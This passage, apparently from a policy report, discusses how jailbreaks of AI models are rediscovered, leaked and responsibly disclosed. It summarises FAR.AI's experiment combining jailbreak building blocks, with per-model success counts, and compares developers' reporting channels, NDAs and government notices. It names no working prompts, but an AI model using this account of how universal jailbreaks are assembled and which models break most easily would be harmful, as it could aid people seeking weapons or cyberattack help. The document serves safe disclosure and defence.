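In this data, most rediscovery happened early. Other people had reported 13.9 percent of the Android flaws within about a month and 20.2 percent within three months. In the model, that is roughly 0.5 percent a day in the first month and 0.13 percent a day in the next two. Part of the drop is an artefact, because hardly anyone reports a flaw again once its fix is public. Still, a team that assumed 0.5 percent a day throughout would expect 36 percent of flaws to be rediscovered within 90 days, well above the 20.2 percent that Herr and colleagues observed.

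The two studies' results differ mainly because they cover different kinds of flaw. Ablon and Bogart think BUSBY's collection is fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold, and such flaws may lie where few others look. Flaws reported to vendors include many found by automatic testing, and two people who run similar tests will often find the same ones. The studies also define rediscovery differently. Ablon and Bogart counted it when a secret flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues counted it when a vendor received a second report. Neither method counts rediscoveries that a criminal or an intelligence agency kept secret, so both probably underestimate the rate.

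The better study to use for a jailbreak depends on how the finder arrived at it. A prompt that a hobbyist wrote in an afternoon is more like the flaws in vendors' records, while one that took specialists months is more like those in BUSBY's collection. The choice changes the estimate a lot. Ignoring leaks, a technique has a 96 percent chance of staying private for 90 days if the daily risk of rediscovery is 0.04 percent, but a 64 percent chance if the risk is 0.5 percent.

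Both studies also predate the language models that now search code for flaws. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using such models were submitting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. In May, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project receives more than one report for maybe a third of its valid security bugs. This is one developer's impression of one project, but it is far above 12.7 percent.

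Others in the same discussion argued that people should treat any flaw found with AI as already public, since another person who asks a model a similar question will get a similar answer. On that view, an embargo has little point. Bagnall's reason to keep coordinating fixes was that language models also make it easier to work out an attack from a patch or announcement. If one company fixes a shared flaw early, attackers can use its patch against the others.

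### How often people rediscover jailbreaks

There is less evidence on jailbreaks. In September 2025 Barton-Cooper realised that a prompt he had written to generate data for a safety project would work as a universal jailbreak with small changes. He got it working reliably on one model in two to three hours, and in about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time. Soon afterwards the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that used similar techniques. Barton-Cooper says they worked independently. He also learned that other researchers had already documented every technique in his prompt.

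One such case cannot give a daily rate, especially since the prompts were similar but not identical and people notice coincidences more readily than their absence. It does show that even if one jailbreak is kept secret, a similar one may appear on social media within months. Barton-Cooper began contacting developers that September. Some fixed the weakness, but others later released new models that the prompt could still break. If the total risk of exposure is 1 percent a day, a technique has less than a 3 percent chance of staying private for a year, so an embargo that waits for the slowest companies may well fail before they act.

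An experiment by FAR.AI gives a better idea of how easy universal jailbreaks are to find. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and wrote software to combine them. These allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested 1,000 that the software drew at random and 500 that one experienced tester chose.

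The test requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. For each model and area, a combination had to pass three rounds:

1. It had to get useful answers to at least half of 8 harmful requests.
2. It then had to do the same with 24 new ones.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least three quarters of the full set of 72.

Combinations that passed all three rounds counted as universal jailbreaks. AI judges scored the answers. When the team checked 600 of the scores against human labels, the judges had passed 2.3 percent of the failures and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

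The table shows the results for the four main models beside FAR.AI's cost estimates, which assume random search. For the two models where the team found none, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower bound.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
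| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About one in sixteen random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and so did 77 percent of the combinations the tester chose. At the random rate, millions of the possible combinations would break the model. Keeping any one of them secret does very little to protect the model's users, because an attacker who never hears of it can easily find another. For a model like this, fixing the whole class of weakness matters far more than keeping one prompt secret.

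Secrecy is worth more for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1,500 attempts produced nothing. But the experiment left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which require more resources and can be especially effective against well-protected models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the zeros in the table do not mean that no jailbreaks exist.

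These results do not translate directly into r, because the experiment measured money rather than time and counted any universal jailbreak, whereas r concerns the rediscovery of a particular one. Two people drawing from 100 million combinations will almost never pick the same one, but they may well find the same weakness. Across the two vulnerable models and five areas, the tester and the random search did well and badly in nearly the same places (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise sharpened attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed. Containment therefore depends on the rate at which people find the underlying weakness, whatever wording they use. A practical test of whether two prompts exploit the same weakness is whether a fix for one would also block the other.

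The rate can also change with each new model, so an estimate made for one version may be badly wrong for the next. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### How techniques leak and circulate

The leak rate, k, is harder to estimate because an organisation may not know, or may not admit, that it has had a leak. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that their exploits usually stopped working because vendors had changed the code, and less often because someone else had found the flaw. None blamed a leak, but they had little idea what their customers did with the exploits, so their impression is weak evidence that leaks are rare.

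A small part of the BUSBY data suggests that outside parties add risk. The group had bought nine of its exploits from other researchers. The flaws behind seven of these had become public, on average in less than a year and a half, compared with an expected life of 6.9 years for the whole collection. At least one outsider, the seller, knows about a purchased exploit from the start. But seven cases are too few to prove much, and the purchased flaws may have been easier to find.

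The finder of a jailbreak may be more likely to leak it than any of the companies. Bounty programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks require finders to sign nondisclosure agreements that can last indefinitely, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many finders choose to publish on X instead. They add that a finder may publish to get attention, to retaliate against a company or to force a quick fix. A team should therefore estimate the finder's leak rate separately from the organisations' and expect the finder's rate to rise if the developer stops replying.

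Once a jailbreak is public, other people start to modify it. Users were already sharing well-known families of jailbreak prompts in 2023, and Timm and colleagues describe forums, social media and chat servers where people now share and improve methods. The team adapted these methods instead of copying the prompts because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of any widely shared prompt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes of searching. A leaked description of how a technique works can therefore be nearly as useful to a skilled reader as the prompt itself, and it may stay useful for longer.

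The harm from some techniques spreads while the techniques themselves stay secret. Customers of a hacking tool like the one Trim built on jailbroken Claude models can benefit from a jailbreak without seeing it, and the seller has a financial reason to hide it from rivals and the model's developer.

Armed groups can pass methods on in person. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Timm and colleagues cite Antonia Juelich's 2026 report on Boko Haram's use of AI, *"God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI"* (Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy), as evidence that terrorist groups use AI in combat and daily operations. They also point to lone attackers who used AI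 to plan shootings and bombings and to governments that used it for cyberattacks. These examples show that dangerous people use the models, but not how many of them needed a jailbreak or where they got it.

A quiet week on public forums is therefore poor evidence that a technique is still private. A developer that hosts its model and keeps records of past use can get better evidence by searching the records from before and after the finder's report for the same pattern. A match from an unrelated account would mean that someone else already has the technique, and the team should then plan as though it were public. Finding no match is less conclusive, since an attacker may have used different wording or another company's model.

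## Reporting it to the developer

Only the developer of a hosted model can block a technique for every user at once, so the finder has to get the details to the right people there and no one else. This is often harder than reporting an ordinary software flaw. Many companies' reporting channels exclude jailbreaks, and some that accept them require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the finder to share the findings. The finder should therefore read the terms of every relevant channel before writing to any of them.

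### What the report should contain

Longpre and Appel propose a standard report for flaws in AI systems. It names the system, gives timestamps, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates and adds tags that help the developer rank it. For a jailbreak, a full report would include:

- the exact model and version, and whether the finder used the developer's app, its programming interface or another company's product
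- the account and the times of the tests, so that staff can find them in their records
- the complete technique and any settings it depends on
- the kinds of harmful request tried, with the number of attempts and successes for each
- whether the model only stopped refusing or the answers also got past the classifiers
- any other developers' models on which the technique works
- who else knows about it, and whether the finder hopes to publish

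The finder usually needs to include only one or two of the model's answers, with the dangerous details blacked out, because the developer's staff can produce more. Anthropic similarly tells researchers in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in the company's software, to exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it exists.

### What to leave out of the first message

A first message may land in a shared inbox that many people can read, so it should leave out the prompt, the harmful answers and any description that would let a reader rebuild the method. The reporter can safely include the model's name, the area of harm, the success rate and the number of developers affected, and ask for a named contact and a secure way to send the rest.

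A vague message may look like one of the many worthless reports that companies receive. Anthropic asks people who email it about a jailbreak to include enough detail to replicate the problem. A finder can first show that the report is credible with test figures and a redacted excerpt, then send the technique once someone on the safety team replies. This precaution is unnecessary for a minor jailbreak, and sending one complete report is quicker.

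Anthropic's rules forbid finders from demanding payment as a condition of disclosure or threatening to publish irresponsibly. A finder who wants to publish can propose a date and ask whether it leaves enough time for a fix.

Finding the right address takes care. Many companies list a contact for security reports in a file called security.txt, kept at a standard place on their websites. Anthropic's file links to a form on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. But that form is for general security reports, and Anthropic's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks and gives a separate email address for them. Old links can also be out of date, because Anthropic has closed an earlier disclosure programme and now sends people to the bug bounty.

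### The channels compared

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The table compares those routes with what the other large US developers offer. Its entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

| Channel | Jailbreaks in scope? | Harms covered | Reward | NDA? | May the finder tell other developers? |
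|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: cyber jailbreak programme | Yes, in Fable 5 | Cyberattacks | None | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: closed bounty | Universal ones | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Up to $25,000 (2025) | Yes | Unclear without consent |
| Anthropic: email address | Yes | Any model safety issue | None offered | None mentioned | Yes, about similar flaws in their services |
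| OpenAI: Bio Bounty | Universal ones | Biological weapons | $50,000 | Yes | Unclear without consent |
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | No, with case-by-case exceptions | Mainly hijacked AI agents, leaked company information and account abuse | Varies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | No, only feedback tools in its products | Unsafe or unlawful answers | None | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | None | None | No | Yes |
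| SpaceXAI | No, but it gives an email address | Any model issue | None offered | No | Yes |

In the last three rows, the finder may tell others only because there is no jailbreak programme to join and so no agreement to sign.

OpenAI's biology programme began as a time-limited contest. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign an NDA if accepted.

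OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March. The bounty excludes jailbreaks but may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. A universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with cyberattacks falls outside the biology programme and may not qualify for this exception, so reporting it may earn no reward.

Jailbreaks also earn smaller rewards than the worst software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that malicious researchers have a reason to use the black market if there are no well-paid, legitimate channels.

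Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. Users get no acknowledgement of a thumbs-down, and Google warns that it may not act on the legal form. Both tools are for reporting individual answers, and neither has a place to describe a method that produces many of them.

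Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name any Chinese developers, but their claim about OpenAI and Anthropic implies that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, have no concrete route either. Outsiders can still try to contact them. According to a CERT/CC notice about two jailbreaks (Cullen, 2025), the centre notified DeepSeek on 6 March 2025. The notice lists the company as "Not Affected".

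### Anthropic's open and closed programmes

Anthropic treats jailbreaks very differently depending on the harm. After the US government's intervention over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks in that model. Anyone may submit one without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme excludes techniques that only make the model reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The announcement names only Fable 5, so a finder who has jailbroken a later model should ask whether the programme covers it.

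Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers the company had not yet released. The programme, which covers jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is closed. Participants may not discuss their findings outside it without Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix.

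Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the contrast better than the severity of the risk. The June suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle cyber reports well, and the timing supports their explanation. But safety is also a reason to treat biology differently. Companies can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, whereas instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. This justifies keeping the prompt and the answers from the public, but not keeping the method from another developer whose model has the same weakness.

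Anthropic has given researchers outside its bounties ways to report biological jailbreaks. In November 2025 its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a form for universal jailbreaks involving biological threats, and its May 2026 bug bounty policy still gives the email address for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that these researchers have nowhere to disclose such a jailbreak safely to a developer is therefore too strong for Anthropic. But unlike the cyber programme, neither route offers a reward or sets out clear terms for this kind of finding.

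### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google is not unusual in keeping jailbreaks out of its reward programmes. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists as sellers of AI products. They searched bounty platforms, security.txt files and the companies' websites, and collected policies for 168 of them. They found no way to report a flaw to the other 96, or 36 percent. Among model developers, only 8 percent lacked a channel.

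Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven of those policies covered jailbreaks, and three of the eleven (27 percent) accepted reports of them. By comparison, nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and ten out of fourteen accepted reports of prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes control of a model. Companies are evidently more willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data than reports of jailbreaks.

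The 27 percent figure is based on very few policies, and the data end in August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their newer programmes. A company may also accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't cover. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed AI flaws even though its policy doesn't mention them.

Piao and colleagues also collected companies' reasons for excluding jailbreaks and similar flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. Meta pointed to results that testers cannot consistently reproduce. OpenAI has argued that such problems are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

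Google's point about sessions makes sense for ordinary bugs, where the usual victim is another user of the same service, but the victim of a weapon or cyberattack developed with a jailbroken model may never have used that model. Even a partial fix makes attacks harder when a complete one is difficult, and as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue, it need not take long. A jailbreak programme could handle unreliable results by setting a minimum success rate. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent if they work at least half the time.

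A better reason for caution is that an open bounty would attract many trivial reports. OpenAI gives the example of jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. A company can avoid most of these reports by accepting only universal jailbreaks in dangerous fields, as the biology bounties do. Google's objections are good grounds for not paying for every jailbreak, but they don't justify making someone who finds a dangerous one use a feedback button.

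### The argument over non-disclosure agreements

The case for NDAs is that a contract gives the finder a stronger reason to wait for a fix before publishing than an informal promise does. It also lets a developer show outsiders unreleased safeguards. A prompt that no longer works on one model may still work on another, so there can be good reason to keep it private even after the first developer fixes the problem.

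Current confidentiality agreements go much further. Anthropic's closed programme covers "even resolved" jailbreaks, and OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 contest covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Read literally, the restriction on communications would stop a participant from revealing that the company had ignored a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that neither programme clearly allows a finder to warn other developers, so reports of the jailbreaks that threaten the most models may reach only one company.

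Broad NDAs may also drive away the people best able to help. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign one merely to tell an organisation about its problems, especially with no guarantee of pay. Hacker News users objected that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest had no recourse if the company rejected their submission. One user with relevant interests wrote that signing an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few forum comments how many skilled testers stay away, but those who refuse to sign are also free to publish what they find.

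Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also expressly permit warnings to governments and other affected developers. This preserves the main benefit of an NDA, though the parties would still have to agree on how much a general description may reveal. Until companies adopt such terms, a finder can ask for these exceptions in writing before signing. If the jailbreak works on several developers' models, settling this before submitting anything is safest, because warning the others later could breach the contract.

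### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use, so a finder could lose an account or face a lawsuit. Longpre and Appel note that companies' bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter research if read broadly. A finder may also worry about laws against unauthorised computer access, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Disclosure policies seldom clarify these legal risks, and many only tell researchers to obey all applicable laws.

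A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of it in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that didn't.

In its bug bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, but the company alone decides what counts as good faith. Researchers must obey all applicable laws, avoid harming users or taking their data, and report without conditions. People who live in countries under US sanctions do not qualify. The promise doesn't mention account bans, and it cannot bind a prosecutor or another company whose model the researcher has also tested.

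The bigger difficulty is that the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Someone who follows its instructions and emails a jailbreak to the address it gives cannot be sure that the safe harbour applies. The policy is also ambiguous about whether a finder may tell other companies. It forbids telling third parties about a flaw without Anthropic's written confirmation, but leaves researchers free to report "similar vulnerabilities" elsewhere. A finder can ask Anthropic to confirm both points in writing and keep a copy of the policy as it stood on the day of the report.

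### Reporting one jailbreak to several developers

Barton-Cooper ran into a combination of these problems when he began reporting his universal jailbreak in September 2025. He used official channels where he could find them and informal ones elsewhere. Some companies had no suitable channel, and overlapping restrictions at others made it hard for an outsider to coordinate a response. He and Gleave say they have had to approach personal contacts on the relevant teams to get attention, which most researchers cannot do.

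In October he wrote to SpaceXAI's address for model issues and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company's newer models resisted the prompt much better in his later tests. The company may have acted on his report without telling him, but nobody has confirmed this.

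Only some of the other developers fixed the weakness. In 2026 Barton-Cooper published an account without the prompt and offered a fuller version to affected developers and government safety institutes. He had to decide alone how much was safe to reveal, and he thinks independent researchers should not have to do that.

This is one finder's account, and he could not see what happened inside the companies. But Gleave describes similar problems at FAR.AI. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen but set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

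### What to do if nobody answers

An automated reply doesn't show that anyone has read the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge bug bounty reports within three business days, which is a reasonable time to wait before sending any company a first reminder. If the reminder gets no answer, the finder can try another official channel, then look for someone on the safety or security team through colleagues, conferences or published papers. These messages should be as guarded as the first, and the finder should keep a dated record of each attempt.

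Waiting is risky because other people may be looking for the same weakness. If the chance of rediscovery is 0.5 percent a day, the chance that someone else will find it during two weeks of silence is about 7 percent (1 − 0.995¹⁴). For a severe technique, a week without a human reply is enough to justify bringing in a coordinator, and an NDA is the main thing that might prevent this. Posting the method to force a response would expose users of every affected model. If the finder needs public pressure, it is much safer to say that a company has not answered a serious report, without naming the technique or the kind of prompt.

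## Telling other developers and governments

A developer that has confirmed a jailbreak can fix its own model, but the technique may also work on its competitors' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same weakness. Whoever holds the confirmed report, whether the first developer or a coordinator, has to decide who else needs to know, how much to tell them and when.

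### Finding out who else is affected

The quickest way to learn whether the technique works on other companies' models is to try it on them, but that leaves the prompt in their records. It is safer to check which models the finder has already tried, then test open-weight models on an isolated machine. If the technique works on several unrelated models, hosted ones may well share the weakness. The team can then ask the developer of each hosted model to test it, or ask a government institute that already has access to several companies' models. Either request requires sharing the method, so the team should agree on an embargo first.

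One failed attempt doesn't show that a model is safe from the technique. If there is no time for more tests, the team should assume that other models are vulnerable. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one jailbreak that worked on eight AI services and another that worked on seven, with almost the same wording each time.

The developer should also tell companies that resell the affected model or build products on it. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's website, cloud providers and products such as the coding tool Cursor. A reseller that passes requests to the developer's servers gets the fix automatically and doesn't need details of the technique, but one that runs its own copy of the model may have to install the fix itself.

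### How much to tell each recipient

A recipient can often do its part without the full method. There are roughly four levels of detail:

| What to share | What the recipient can do with it | What a leak would give away |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists, with the area of harm and the severity grade | Assign staff and name a contact | That a search is worth the effort |
| Signs of use, such as suspect accounts or fingerprints of known prompts | Search past records and watch for new attempts | Little, unless the signs describe the prompts |
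| Examples for training a classifier, without the harmful answers | Train and test a block | Often enough for a skilled reader to work out the method |
| The full method | Reproduce the result, try variations and check the fix | Everything |

The usual fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. A company can compute hashes for the prompts in its records and look for a match without seeing the original prompt. But changing one character changes the hash, so this method finds only exact copies.

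Developers of vulnerable hosted models will usually need the full method eventually, because a classifier trained on a few examples may miss variations. A government institute that will test the fix needs it too. An agency deciding whether to intervene can generally work from the severity grade and the evidence behind it. A business that only uses the model needs, at most, the signs that someone is using the method.

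Developers already publish some information about attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists eight OpenAI reports on malicious use, published between February 2024 and October 2025. Such reports appear after the company has acted, which is too late to help during an embargo. They do show that a company can describe an attacker's behaviour without publishing a working jailbreak.

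### What happened when CERT/CC carried the message

CERT/CC published two notices about jailbreaks in 2025. The first, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (CERT/CC, 2025), concerned only OpenAI. CERT/CC notified the company on 16 December 2024 and reproduced the jailbreak several times. ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies, but still answered it. CERT/CC published the notice on 30 January 2025, 45 days after the notification, and reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

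The second notice covered the two jailbreaks that worked across the industry. CERT/CC published it on 25 April 2025, after contacting seven companies:

| Company | Date notified | Days before publication | Statement recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

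In the body of the notice, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The individual vendor entries contain only DeepSeek's statement, so outsiders cannot tell which of the others changed their services. The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as vulnerable but has no entry for Microsoft, so there is no public record that anyone told the company.

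DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and that it would keep improving its protections. Its "Not Affected" status applies only to the first jailbreak, and CERT/CC still names DeepSeek among the services on which both worked. The company's reply doesn't seem to address whether the technique still works, which is what a coordinator needs to know.

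CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, so the companies may have handled them less urgently than they would a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The case still shows that a coordinator can reach rival companies, including a Chinese one, and set a publication date for all of them. However, the coordinator could not get most of them to state publicly what they had done.

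### All at once or in stages

Each company that learns of the technique can protect its users, but the technique could also leak from that company. At the illustrative leak rate of 0.05 percent a day, telling one more developer adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a leak during a 30-day embargo. A leak would put the users of every vulnerable model at risk. If there are ten such models with similar numbers of users, the expected harm from telling one more developer is the same as from a 15 percent chance of exposing the users of one model.

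Failing to tell a company whose model is vulnerable is usually a worse mistake than telling one whose model resists the technique. The vulnerable company's users are almost certain to be exposed if the finder publishes after the embargo. Sharing the full method with a company whose model resists it mostly adds risk, because that company gains little from it.

Telling everyone on the same day is best when the technique works unchanged on several models and other people could easily find it. If one company fixes its model first, users who notice that a certain kind of request has stopped working may try it on other models. A developer warned weeks early can also advertise its model as safer while its competitors are still vulnerable.

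Telling companies in stages makes sense when most of the danger lies in one model. If a technique unlocks expert-level hacking in the strongest model and little of value in the others, that model's developer can hear first and the other companies a few days later. Stages also make sense when a recipient has poor security or has not accepted the embargo. But a company that hears later still needs enough time before publication. X had about a third as much time as the five companies that CERT/CC told first.

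In most cases, the coordinator can combine the two approaches. It notifies every affected developer of the flaw on the same day, stating how serious it is and when the embargo should end. It then sends each company the full method as soon as that company names a contact, accepts the embargo and provides a secure way to receive it. A company that is slow to meet these conditions delays only itself, and careless companies don't get the method until they arrange to protect it.

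### Sending one report to many recipients

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. They released FLARE-AI, a free online tool, on 1 July 2026 to reduce this to one form, with six required questions and up to 30 in all. The tool turns the answers into a standard report that other software can read, suggests recipients and lets the sender choose among them.

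When it was released, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tested prototypes by filing reports on real flaws they had found earlier, but Longpre and colleagues left FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and repair times to future research. There is no public count of jailbreaks that companies have fixed because of it.

CERT/CC is one of the places a developer can report a technique. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports enter VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate cases. Staff at CERT/CC and on the university's AI security incident team review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with other affected companies. A developer with no contacts at its competitors can therefore reach them through CERT/CC.

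Anyone sending an unfixed jailbreak through FLARE-AI should check the suggested recipients and remove any incident databases that publish what they receive until the embargo ends. The tool doesn't store reports centrally by default, because its makers recognised that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, but each recipient still keeps a copy. The form should also state whether the finder has published the jailbreak or soon intends to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this was critical for setting priorities, but of the 12 existing systems surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked for it.

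### Sharing between competitors

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share information with each other directly, without a coordinator. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives jailbreaks as an example of what the agreement covers. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to improve safeguards, generate training data that closes a known gap or test their own models. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, because concerns about both often keep companies from sharing information.

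In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. The Forum later credited these exchanges with concrete security improvements at member companies. It didn't say how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many models they fixed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked it to publish how much members use the agreement. A collection of known jailbreaks is also useful for training classifiers long after the jailbreaks were discovered, so sharing one doesn't show that members warn each other within days of a new discovery.

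As of May 2026 the participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot AI and SpaceXAI were not included. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four main models to break in FAR.AI's tests. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers. Until it does, a member that has warned the Forum still needs to contact these four companies directly or through CERT/CC.

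### Telling a government

A government can test a fix, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, or restrict a model. It may already know about the jailbreak. Before GPT-5.6 launched publicly, testers at the UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, many of them within hours, according to *Policy Pulse*'s account of OpenAI's published safety documentation.

After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate US agencies of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so the agencies can test them. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June fix. Anthropic set no deadline for notification and did not define "significant", but its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could supply a threshold.

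In June, Amazon's report reached the US government and export controls followed, which is another reason to prepare the first message carefully. It should include the severity grade, a comparison with what weaker models can do, and the expected date of a fix. An official who receives only alarming examples may conclude that withdrawing the model is the only safe choice.

The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form a voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for these vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and the clearinghouse is better suited to the software flaws that a jailbroken model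 finds than to the jailbreak itself.

The government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, had begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities from across industries by its launch, according to the White House announcement quoted in Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

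Gold Eagle uses VINCE, the same system CERT/CC uses to receive jailbreak reports. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* describes it as working within VINCE to speed up the first review of reports, and Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that VINCE reports go to Gold Eagle for triage. A sensitive report could therefore have more readers than the sender expects, so the sender should ask who will see it before attaching the method.

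Companies also need to check whether they are legally protected when they share information. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that the core protections for sharing information under a 2015 cybersecurity law would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. Companies should not assume that agencies pass warnings to each other, either. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) found no sign in October of CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, in the government's newest AI security project.

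### What the law requires

Most legal duties to notify a government begin only after harm, so they rarely cover a jailbreak that nobody has misused.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Does a jailbreak that has caused no harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No, but the developer may have to update its risk report |
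| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
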